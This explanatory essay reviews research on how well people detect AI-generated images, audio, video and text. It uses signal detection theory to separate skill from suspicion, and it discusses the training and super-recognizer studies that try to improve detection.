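# Defenses That Depend on Human Discernment When People Can No Longer Detect AI Output

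## The judgments these defenses require, and the argument that AI defeats them

Many protections against deception rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. A voter has to notice that a video is fake, a reader has to see that an article misleads, and a reviewer has to catch code that will not do its job. Most of these defenses are older than generative AI, the software that produces text, images, audio and video on request. They have come under strain because people now often cannot tell its output from human work. How much protection is lost depends on what each defense requires a person to tell apart, which varies a good deal.

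On Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake video, in which AI imitates real people, appeared on Facebook in the style of a bulletin from the state broadcaster RTÉ. An imitation of a well-known newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had pulled out. A fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and an imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically. The video got almost 30,000 views in the nearly 12 hours before Facebook removed it, according to *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (The Irish Times, 2025). It convinced many people, according to *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (Carey, 2025).

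Telling whether a camera ever recorded these people saying these words takes an *origin judgment*, which means deciding whether a human or an AI made an item, or whether a recording is authentic. The presenters' lip movements were one clue. RTÉ's technology correspondent, whom Carey quotes, thought them "not great", though Connolly looked "pretty realistic". A clearer clue was the name of the account that posted the video, RTÉ News AI.

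Deciding whether Connolly had in fact withdrawn requires a separate *truth judgment*, which is a decision about whether what an item says or shows is true. A viewer could have made it without studying anyone's lips, by checking RTÉ's own website or Connolly's campaign. Viewers also had reason to doubt the story, because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning weeks earlier and the election was going ahead with his name still on the ballot. RTÉ later broadcast the fake bulletin with a label stating that AI had made it. The footage was still AI-made, but a viewer who read the label came away with a true belief.

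A *manipulation judgment* means deciding whether an item uses a misleading persuasion technique, such as fearmongering or a false dilemma. The clip presented its news as minutes old, which discourages checking, and falsely claimed the authority of a trusted broadcaster. Anyone can see the urgency, but only someone who already knows that the bulletin is not RTÉ's can see that the claim to authority is false. The manipulation judgment here therefore depends partly on the origin judgment.

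Suppose the viewer asks a chatbot to check the video, or an editor receives an AI-written fact check of it. Each must then make a *quality judgment*, which means deciding whether a piece of work, such as an answer, a proof or code, is correct and does what the person asked for.

Some parts of a video can be real while others are fake. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026) describes videos that circulated before the US midterm elections. One of them attacked the Senate candidate Sherrod Brown with an apparently AI-manipulated newscast that included pictures of his former staff. Haya Akbik, a former intern, called the claims the video attributed to her "completely made up". The people and their names were real but the newscast was not, so a viewer who recognized a face could not tell from that whether the allegation was true.

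### Where the judgments come apart

"AI-made", "false" and "manipulative" mean different things. They are easy to confuse because the examples that make the news are usually all three, but plenty of ordinary material is only one of them, or none.

An article written by AI can still be true. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 through an automated detector, which flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-written. They checked by hand 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. AI origin is therefore a warning sign, but a reader who treated it as proof of falsehood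 would have rejected the 59 AI articles in which they found no such claim.

The 5 human articles are the opposite case, and articles like them are more common than the percentage suggests. The detector classified about 91% of the whole collection as human-written and about 5% as entirely AI-generated. If the error rates from the hand check held throughout, roughly two thirds of the articles with a hallucinated claim would be human work, leaving aside articles of mixed authorship. Deliberate falsehood is also common without AI. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, confirmed or suspected AI involvement in 24% of the fact checks it published during the period that *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers. A perfect AI detector would have found nothing in the other three quarters or so.

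An authentic clip can also deceive if its caption is false, as when somebody posts real footage of an old flood as today's. Here the correct origin judgment ("this recording is genuine") can mislead. Forensic tools that inspect pixels cannot detect this kind of deception because nobody has altered the pixels. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation that fact checkers had examined, found such deception extremely common. Its data end in late 2023, before AI images and video reached their present quality, so its proportions are out of date. False captions may also be harder for a crowd to settle. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that raters on Community Notes, where users attach corrections to posts and rate each other's notes, reached agreement less often on miscaptioned material than on AI-generated material.

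The last case is a warning that was both emotional and accurate. On 28 August 2005, the day before Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana, the forecaster Robert Ricks of the US National Weather Service issued a bulletin predicting that most of the area would be "uninhabitable for weeks" and that people caught in the wind would face "certain death" if debris struck them. The language was so unusual for a bulletin that people at first questioned whether it was legitimate, as the Baton Rouge television station WBRZ recalled in *The urgent warning before Katrina that changed weather forecasts* (2025). Some news agencies took it for a hoax, according to UGA Extension, the outreach service of the University of Georgia. Anyone who had learned to treat frightening language as a sign of manipulation would have wrongly dismissed the warning and might have died.

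### What each defense needs from a person

*Prebunking* is warning people about misleading claims or techniques before they meet them, and *inoculation* is prebunking that also includes a weakened example and its refutation. *Lateral reading* is checking what other sources say about a page instead of examining the page itself. A *provenance record* is signed data or a watermark stating where a file came from and how it was changed. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not produce or fully check unaided.

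| Defense | What a person has to tell apart | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fakes by eye or ear | Synthetic from authentic | Origin |
| Prebunking a technique | Manipulative from honest persuasion | Manipulation |
| Prebunking a particular claim | That false claim from true ones | Truth |
| Media literacy training | Reliable from unreliable information | Mostly truth; origin where lessons teach visual flaws |
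| Source checking, including lateral reading | Claims that good sources support from claims they do not | Truth |
| AI labels and provenance records | True from false, once the label has settled the origin | Truth |
| Human review of AI work, including scalable oversight | Correct from faulty work | Quality |

In the row on labels, the viewer doesn't have to judge origin because the label states it. The viewer still has to decide what the label implies, and people seem to get this wrong. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people true and false news claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims that came with them, as lawmakers hope. It also made participants more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing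 to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label. Participants treated the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true, though the label only described the image's origin.

Judging quality depends even less on detecting AI. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 studies of whether people can recognize AI output, Ramos (2026) points out that checking a scientific paper's methods and results is the same job whoever or whatever wrote the prose. A reviewer who can't tell whether AI wrote a paper can still find an error in its analysis.

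### The argument, premise by premise

The case against human discernment usually runs like this:

1. The defense works only if people can tell X from Y.
2. AI output removes people's ability to tell X from Y.
3. So the defense fails.

The argument's first premise is that a defense requires people to tell X from Y, and its second is that they no longer can. The conclusion that the defense fails follows only if X and Y mean the same thing in both premises. If both premises use "synthetic" and "authentic", the argument against spotting fakes is valid, and anyone who rejects it has to dispute the second premise on the evidence. But prebunking requires people to tell "manipulative" content from "honest" content, while most of the evidence offered for the second premise comes from experiments on "AI-made" and "human-made" content. That evidence doesn't show that people have lost the ability prebunking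 requires, so the conclusion that prebunking fails doesn't follow.

Careful writers can switch between the two judgments within a few sentences. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Siwei Lyu (2026), a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, expects that the "meaningful line of defense will shift away from human judgment" toward signed media and forensic software, and adds that looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate. This is a reasonable forecast about judgments of origin, and the rest of the article suggests that Lyu means no more than that. Taken literally, though, "human judgment" also includes the viewer who ignores the pixels and looks up whether Connolly has withdrawn. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, keep closer to their evidence. They found that participants could not reliably distinguish AI-written from human-written news, and concluded that detection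 by users "is not a viable defense", where detection means detecting origin. They also warn against tests that offer only "real" and "fake" as answers, since an AI's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation.

A defender of the broader argument can repair it by showing directly that AI output makes people worse at judging truth, manipulation or quality, or by adding the premise that people who cannot judge origin cannot make the other judgment either. That premise holds in some cases. If a recording is the only evidence that an event happened, people who cannot tell whether the recording is authentic cannot tell whether the event happened. The premise also holds where people relied on a cue that AI now imitates easily. Ramos gives the example of personal statements in applications for medical training, where readers had long taken polished writing as a sign of a good candidate. Polish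 was a poor cue even when applicants had to pay an editor for it, and now it is almost worthless. Anyone who uses the premise still has to argue for it separately for each defense.

The argument is also weak in its use of the words "removes" and "fails". Abilities mostly decline by degrees, and a defense that works badly can still do some good. To find out how much ability is left, researchers need a measure that distinguishes skill from a general tendency to be suspicious.

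### Telling skill from suspicion

Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that a person can catch more fakes either by getting better at telling fake from real or by calling more things fake. Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, distinguishes between the two.

It starts from two percentages. The *hit rate* is the share of bad items that the judge flags as bad. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that the judge wrongly flags. "Bad" stands for whatever the task is to find, so it can mean synthetic, false, manipulative or faulty. (Some studies of news count the other way round, and call it a hit when somebody accepts a true story.)

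The theory then supposes that each item leaves the judge with some amount of suspicion. Good items form one bell curve along this scale, and bad items form another, further up if the judge has any skill. The judge picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves. *Response bias*, written c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

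d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell fake items from genuine ones. Somebody who flags 90% of the fakes and 90% of the genuine items as fake has a d′ of zero despite the high hit rate. A negative c means that the judge leans toward answering "fake", and a positive c means that the judge leans toward "genuine".

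Suppose a training course raises people's hit rate from 60% to 75%, but also raises their false-alarm rate from 20% to 34%. Their d′ is 0.253 + 0.842 before the course and 0.674 + 0.412 afterwards, which is about 1.09 in both cases. The last row of the table gives the result for a course that raised hits by the same amount but left false alarms unchanged.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
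|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| After training | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 |
| If judgment had improved | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | +0.08 |

Out of 100 fakes and 100 genuine items, the trained group catches 15 more fakes and rejects 14 more genuine items. The course has only taught suspicion, yet a study that published only the hit rate would make it look like a success. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that this had happened with two well-known inoculation games, though the games' defenders dispute this. The paper also notes that d′ and c, as defined here, assume two bell curves of the same width. A fuller method, which plots hits against false alarms at many cut-offs, avoids that assumption.

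People's bias toward judging content as real or AI-made can shift without any training course. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined a Reddit forum where users guess whether posts are AI-made. Users grew more suspicious of both AI and genuine posts, and the odds of mistaking a genuine post for AI rose by about 16% a month.

These measures also allow a rough test of the bridging premise. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 people to judge both the origin and the truth of the same news fragments. When a fragment was true and AI-written, participants identified its origin correctly 44.6% of the time, slightly below chance. They correctly rejected 75.1% of the false AI-written fragments as untrue and wrongly rejected 34.2% of the true ones, giving a d′ of about 1.08. Participants therefore had a fair ability to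 tell true from false in text whose origin they could barely guess. These figures are pooled across short texts from GPT-4o and older or smaller models, and later systems may well write more convincing falsehoods.

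## How well people tell AI-made images, voices, video and text from human-made ones

People have become worse at spotting AI-made images as the images have improved. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, US adults recognized about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Das describes the 54% figure as close to chance in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*.

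The 71% and 54% are both hit rates, so the 54% amounts to guessing only if people also call about 54% of real photographs AI-made. If they wrongly flagged just 20% of the photographs, their d′ would be 0.94, a fair amount of skill. The comparison between old and new generators can be more reliable than the comparison with chance. If the same people judge both sets of images against the same photographs, the false-alarm rate is the same for both, and a fall in hits from 71% to 54% lowers d′ by about 0.45 whatever that rate is.

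### Images

Older surveys show a similar decline. In October 2024, participants in Conjointly's *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* correctly identified 51% of real photographs and 48% of AI images. Both figures were lower than in the survey firm's June 2023 test, and accuracy on AI images fell more.

People recognize images from some AI generators much more often than images from others, even when the models are roughly the same age. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 people 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, half real and half from five leading generators. Participants recognized 63.7% of the AI pictures overall but, as Ramos notes, only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. An average for "AI images" therefore depends heavily on which generators the researchers picked.

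The strongest evidence against a general collapse comes from portraits. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 people judged 20 images each and recognized 84.7% of the AI portraits and 85.7% of the real ones. They did worse on images from ChatGPT-4o (80.4%) than on those from Google's Imagen 3 (88.9%), but 80.4% is still far above Epoch's average for models as old as ChatGPT-4o's image generator, which dates from March 2025. The participants' youth may have helped, because other research has found that accuracy falls with age.

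More than 50,000 people took the online test described in Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*, and correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. Some participants caught only 32% of the AI images and others caught all of them, though part of that spread must be luck, because many people judged only a handful. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues found a success rate of 62% across about 287,000 judgments by over 12,500 players of an online quiz. According to Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip*, the researchers thought this probably overestimated people's current ability, because newer generators had come out since.

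The lowest results come from *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,276 participants classified images, audio, silent video and video with sound in a survey that imitated a news feed. The synthetic items came from publicly available tools, none newer than 2024. Participants were right 51.2% of the time overall and 49.4% on images.

The table separates skill (d′) from suspicion (c) in the tests that have separate accuracy figures for AI-made and human-made items. It also includes a small test from *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), in which 33 high school art students judged six human and six AI artworks. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from percentages pooled over many people.

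| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 | +0.02 |
| Online image test, Kellogg Insight | 76% | 26% | 1.35 | −0.03 |
| Artworks, Razak | 50% | 30% | 0.51 | +0.26 |
| Imitation news feed, all media, Cooke and colleagues | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.09 | +0.33 |
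| Image survey of 2024, Conjointly | 48% | 49% | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The people in the last two rows were guessing, or close to it, while those in the first row did well enough for their ability to be useful in real life. The claim that "people cannot tell" is accurate for the imitation news feed but clearly wrong for the portraits, so anyone who repeats it should specify which pictures and which people they mean.

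Cooke's participants correctly identified only 38.8% of synthetic items, but they did no worse than guessing overall because they tended to call items authentic whether or not they were. They gave that answer for 61.2% of synthetic items and 64.6% of authentic ones. Participants in *Is this real?* showed the same tendency when they judged pictures of faces, and their accuracy was also near chance.

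### What "at chance" means in the pooled studies

Much of the commentary on this subject leans on a single meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. Diel and colleagues, in *As good as chance*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants, which they found in searches that ended in October 2024. They concluded that detection is "consistently at chance level" in every medium. The estimates behind that phrase look like this:

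| Medium | Results pooled | Mean accuracy | Interval around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All media | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Here "at chance" means that the interval includes 50%, so the data do not rule out guessing. For audio, the best estimate is 62%, with an interval from 38% to 83%, so the data do not rule out 80% accuracy either. The interval is that wide because there were only eight results and they were inconsistent, so we know little about how well people detect AI-made audio. The evidence for images is firmer, because Cooke's team measured people's accuracy many thousands of times and got 49.4%.

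A second meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), combined 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants, and found a mean accuracy of 56.1%. That is about half a percentage point above the overall mean in *As good as chance*, yet Stockner and colleagues concluded that people perform above chance. The two papers reached opposite conclusions because their estimates differ in precision. Both estimates mean that, on an even mix of real and fake items, a person gets about 11 in 20 right on average.

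The abstract of *As good as chance* also contains a figure that people are likely to misquote. It gives an odds ratio of 0.64 and states that participants have "a 39% chance of detecting deepfakes, which is worse than chance". Converting odds of 0.64 to a probability does give 39% (0.64 ÷ 1.64), but this works only if 0.64 is the odds of catching a fake. An odds ratio usually compares two sets of odds, such as those of being right about fakes and those of being right about genuine items. In that case, 0.64 would mean that people do worse on fakes than on real items, but it wouldn't show how often they catch fakes. This is the safer reading, and Stockner's team found the same pattern for faces.

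Averages like these also mix good fakes with bad ones. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment in which viewers caught 71% of low-quality deepfake videos but only 24% of high-quality ones. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and found that accuracy varied widely and that the studies used different measures, which made their results hard to compare. A pooled mean reflects the fakes used in the studies, most of which are now several years old.

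### Voices and video

Listeners seem to have kept more of their ability to detect AI output than viewers or readers have. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, from 2023, listeners misclassified about a quarter of the clips, which is unreliable but much better than guessing. They also beat chance in all three voice studies in Ramos's review of work published in 2025 and 2026. In one of those studies, 36 Korean speakers were right 75.4% of the time. But Cooke's participants were right only 53.7% of the time on audio alone.

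The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people mistook voice clones, which imitate a particular person, for the real speaker in 80% of cases. This is a miss rate, so it can't be compared with an accuracy of 54% or 75%. Judging the listeners' skill would also require knowing how often they accepted genuine recordings of the speaker. Recognizing a speaker is also a different task from detecting AI. A listener may accept a clone of Anna's voice because it sounds like her, but might have noticed something artificial if asked whether a machine was talking. The 80% figure is still more relevant to fraud, because someone who gets a call that seems to be from a relative in trouble is trying to decide whether the caller is that relative.

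Sound helps people judge video. Cooke's team showed 30 of their clips both with and without the soundtrack, and accuracy rose from 50.7% to 55.9% when people could hear it. With sound, a forger can make mistakes in the audio as well as the picture. Clips that combined fake pictures with authentic sound were harder to judge (43.4% correct) than clips in which both were synthetic (49%). Viewers also did slightly better when they understood the language (54.5%) than when it was foreign to them (51.3%). Cooke and colleagues expect these small differences to disappear as generators improve.

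The quality of the voice also affects how well people detect deepfakes. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, ran five experiments in which 2,215 people had to tell real political speeches from invented ones. Deepfakes were harder to recognize when the voice came from the best text-to-speech software of the time than when it came from an actor.

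Evidence on video becomes outdated fastest. Most of these studies used face swaps, altered lip movements or clips from early generators, but current systems can generate video and matching sound together. The 57% in *As good as chance* is best read as how well people did against fakes from 2024 and earlier.

### Text and conversation

Readers have done about as badly as the label "at chance" suggests, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Of the 24 estimates for text in the review by Ramos, only two were reliably above 50%. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, however, and twelve of the text studies had 21 judges or fewer. With eight judges, an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with anything from about 22% to 78%. A study of that size could hardly have shown that people beat chance unless they were very good indeed. (Many of these small groups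 were also specialists judging work in their own field.)

The larger studies in the review are more informative. A group of 151 consumers classified restaurant reviews as human-written or AI-written with 53.2% accuracy, and 565 students and other adults performed at about chance when they judged whether social media accounts were bots or humans. But 576 Hungarian readers did better, correctly judging whether a human or an AI had written short narratives 66% of the time. Generators may have been weaker in Hungarian than in English, or AI text may be easier to detect in stories than in reviews.

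In *Can Humans Tell?*, a study of AI-written news, Loth and colleagues asked people to rate each text on two sliders, one from "machine" to "human" and the other from "fake" to "legitimate". They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on texts by six models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. Ratings of origin did not differ significantly between machine-written and human-written texts, and no model stood out as easier to recognize than the others.

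The evidence is weaker than the paper's flat answer, "they cannot", suggests. About 98% of the texts in the pool were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing, so few that the comparison could easily miss a modest difference. The published counts also conflict, because 1,054 participants judging at least five texts each, as the paper describes, would have made at least 5,270 judgments, more than the total it reports. The result agrees with the larger text studies but is weak support on its own.

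In the same experiment, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Three quarters of the participants judged 22 texts or fewer, so the decline comes from an unusually persistent minority. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and it would matter for anyone who screens material all day for work. If tired judges drift toward "fake", they will wrongly label more honest writers' work as AI-generated.

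People don't seem to detect AI much better in conversation, where they can ask probing questions, than in finished text. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took it for a human 77% of the time. This too is a miss rate, and a full assessment also needs how often the same people took human partners for human. Even without that figure, the result shows that a person who relies on noticing a chatbot within five minutes will usually fail to notice GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

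### Why people get it wrong

People look for flaws that generators no longer make often. Razak's art students said they looked for distorted anatomy and overly smooth rendering, and they recognized exactly half of the AI pictures. Distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared from AI images, according to an expert interviewed for CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026). Outdated cues can also mislead people, because someone who sees five fingers on each hand may take that as evidence that the picture is real. General familiarity with synthetic media doesn't fix this. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who called themselves highly familiar with it scored 51.9%, and people who had never heard of it scored 51.1%.

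Researchers disagree about AI-generated faces. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites work on an earlier generation of software in which observers judged AI-generated faces to be more trustworthy than real ones. A common explanation is that generators are trained on huge numbers of photographs and tend to produce faces near the average, while real faces are often odder. Average faces look familiar and pleasant, and viewers who expect a fake to look odd take their ordinariness as a sign that they are real.

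Studies disagree on whether faces are harder to judge than other subjects. Cooke's participants did worst on faces (46.6%) and best on landscapes (54.7%). The researchers suggest that people see a face as a whole, and so overlook small flaws that they would notice in a plate of food. Roca and colleagues found the reverse in their Microsoft quiz, with about 65% correct on people and 59% on nature, and suggested that human brains are good at faces. The way people perceive faces can't easily explain both results. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites experiments that favor the second explanation, at least for video. Deepfakes were harder to detect when faces were turned upside down or partly covered, which suggests that seeing the whole face helps. The two image tests may differ simply because the teams used different generators and pictures.

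Most people overestimate their ability to spot AI-made content. In Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, 57% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that the share who felt confident or extremely confident about images rose from 31% in June 2023 to around 42% in late 2024, while accuracy in the firm's tests fell. The share was still 42% in September 2025.

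Everyday experience probably makes people overconfident about spotting AI output. They remember the clumsy fakes they caught, and nobody tells them about the ones they missed. Someone who has spotted fifty AI pictures this year may have seen sixty or six thousand, so that count doesn't show how reliably they detect them.

Confidence is sometimes informative, though. Among the 1,667 people who judged portraits, those who felt surer of their ability tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match). But people had real skill at that test. Where they have hardly any, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and viewers can't tell whether they are looking at the kind of picture they can judge well.

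The last reason is that whoever posts a fake chooses which one to post. If only one output in ten is free of visible flaws, a person who generates 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean one (1 − 0.9²⁰), and will use that one. A deceiver can therefore do far better than the generator's average with a few minutes of work. Researchers who test people on random outputs make the task too easy by comparison, while those who hand-pick convincing examples come closer to what a deceiver would do. This choice probably explains some of the disagreement between studies.

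### How far the laboratory results carry over

Nearly all of these experiments show items without their usual context. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* points out that earlier studies typically use a fixed set of items and explicitly ask participants to evaluate them. Even the imitation news feed had no captions, comments or account names, and participants could not look anything up. Cooke and colleagues left these out to measure perception alone. Irish voters who saw the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly had more context, including the account name "RTÉ News AI".

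This is a good reason not to read 51% as how often people will be right in daily life. It's a weaker reason to think they can detect fakes by sight or sound better than the tests show, because checking the source works just as well when a fake video has no detectable flaws.

The experiments also make detection easier by telling people to look for fakes. Almost nobody scrolling through a feed asks whether a machine made each picture. Ramos's review describes a study in which people had a text conversation with a partner who might be a chatbot. Those who knew of this possibility beforehand identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. The study had only 21 participants, all women, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result for video, in which people identified 10.7% of AI-generated videos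 when these had no warning label and 21.6% when they had one.

Earlier tests often gave participants further help that people don't get in everyday life. *As Good as a Coin Toss* lists asking which of two items shown side by side is fake, giving instant feedback, allowing unlimited time, and announcing what share of the items is synthetic. Cooke's team suspect that their participants did worse on audio and video than those in most previous studies because they didn't have this help, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The share of fakes may not matter much. Groh and colleagues varied it in their experiments on political speeches and found no statistically significant effect on how well people told real from fake.

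Which of these distortions is larger depends on what the person is doing. Someone who has a reason to doubt a video and ten minutes to check it will usually do better than the laboratory figures, because most of the useful evidence lies outside the video. A person half watching while waiting for a bus will probably do worse, because participants in the experiments were trying to spot fakes. A defense that relies on inattentive viewers to catch fakes by eye requires them to do better than participants in most of these studies did after being warned.

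## Whether training, expertise or groups restore the ability to spot AI output

Most people in those experiments had no training, which may partly explain their poor results. Researchers have tried to improve these results by training people, looking for those with unusual skill, and pooling the answers of groups. Each approach has raised accuracy in some experiments, though mostly against generators that are now several years old.

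### Teaching people to find flaws

The obvious way to train people is to teach them a list of common errors, such as extra fingers, odd earrings or a tooth in the middle of the mouth. This has helped a little. In an early experiment that Högemann and colleagues summarize, people classified 48.2% of faces correctly without training and 59% after studying typical flaws. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* tested 184 people, and those given a short training session scored only 2.79 percentage points higher than those without it. The training also seemed to make people worse at recognizing real faces, so some of what they learned was probably just to be more suspicious.

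Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, separated the two effects. In a course of about five minutes, participants saw six fake faces with a note on what was wrong with each, practised on ten trials with feedback, and then looked at the flawed examples again. The fakes came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network (GAN) released in 2021. In a GAN, one network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from photographs, and another is trained to generate pictures that the first mistakes for photographs. Some participants were super-recognizers, who have an exceptional ability to recognize faces. The trained and untrained groups were different people.

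| Group | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | +0.74 | −0.02 |

After five minutes of training, ordinary participants still did no better than chance at spotting AI-generated faces. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* reported that the training "greatly improves" people's ability to spot fakes, and the participants' hit rate did rise from 31% to 51%. However, their d′ and c imply that they also called about half of the real faces fake. Training raised d′ in both ordinary participants and super-recognizers, and Gray's team found no statistically significant difference between the gains, but ordinary participants had started so far below zero that they only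 reached chance. The super-recognizers gained some usable skill, catching many more fakes while their false-alarm rate stayed at roughly 37%.

A second test had similar results. Participants saw a real face and a fake one side by side and had to pick the fake, so being suspicious of every face could not help them. Trained super-recognizers got 64% right, and trained ordinary participants got 48%.

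The untrained participants' d′ was reliably below zero, so they must have perceived some difference between real and fake faces and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### Teaching people to judge the whole face

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (PNAS, 2026) describes a course that Dawel, George and colleagues designed to address that mistake. Their earlier work found that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People judge these qualities accurately but misjudge which ones indicate an AI face and which indicate a real one.

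The 45 participants rated about 100 faces on those six qualities. The researchers told them which faces were AI-made but let them work out how the qualities differed between the two kinds. Participants took tests before and after the training, with faces that the training had not used. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on a test that involved finding the AI face among three.

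Guessing would give 33% on this test, so people started only slightly above chance. Assuming the usual normal distributions, the improvement corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.2 to about 1.65, far more than Gray's team achieved by training people on flaws. Greater suspicion can't explain the improvement, because every trio contained exactly one fake. All 45 people improved, and several came close to 100%. Their confidence also became a reasonable guide to their accuracy, which it had not been before.

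A control study ruled out the possibility that people had improved simply by taking the test twice. It is less clear that they improved because of the six qualities, since they also saw about a hundred labelled faces and might have picked up something else that StyleGAN3's pictures have in common. A Canadian laboratory repeated the training with new participants, and it worked as well online as in person. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy there rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in less than an hour.

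All of this concerns StyleGAN3, which Gray's team also used and which makes portraits of people who don't exist. Many newer systems, such as Adobe Firefly, are instead diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel said the team still had to find out whether the training carries over to other AI-generated faces. The researchers also don't yet know how long the benefit lasts, or whether children and older adults would gain as much.

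### People with a talent for faces

Super-recognizers seem to learn part of Dawel's lesson without being taught. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, used neural networks to map how faces differ, and found that AI faces cluster nearer the center of the map, where average faces lie. The closer a face was to the center, the more often super-recognizers called it AI-made. Other participants didn't show this pattern. According to Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, they relied on apparent age instead and tended to assume that older-looking faces were real.

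The advantage was small, however. Across 200 faces, the 36 super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time, against 50.7% for the comparison group of 89 motivated volunteers. A company that used super-recognizers instead of ordinary staff to screen profile pictures could expect 43 mistakes per hundred instead of 49. Some of the best individual scores came from people who were not super-recognizers. In UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Dunn wonders whether some people are "super-AI-face-detectors" with a separate talent.

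If such people exist, their skill may not extend beyond faces. An earlier study of deepfake videos, cited by Gray and colleagues, found no difference between super-recognizers and other people. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 young adults on both faces and cloned voices. Their average d′ was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices, and skill at one explained only about 2% of the variation in skill at the other. Confidence carried over much more, with confidence about faces explaining about two thirds of the variation in confidence about voices. For voices, though, people's confidence was not a useful guide to when they were right. An investigator known for spotting fake photographs could therefore be a poor judge of a suspicious phone call without realizing it.

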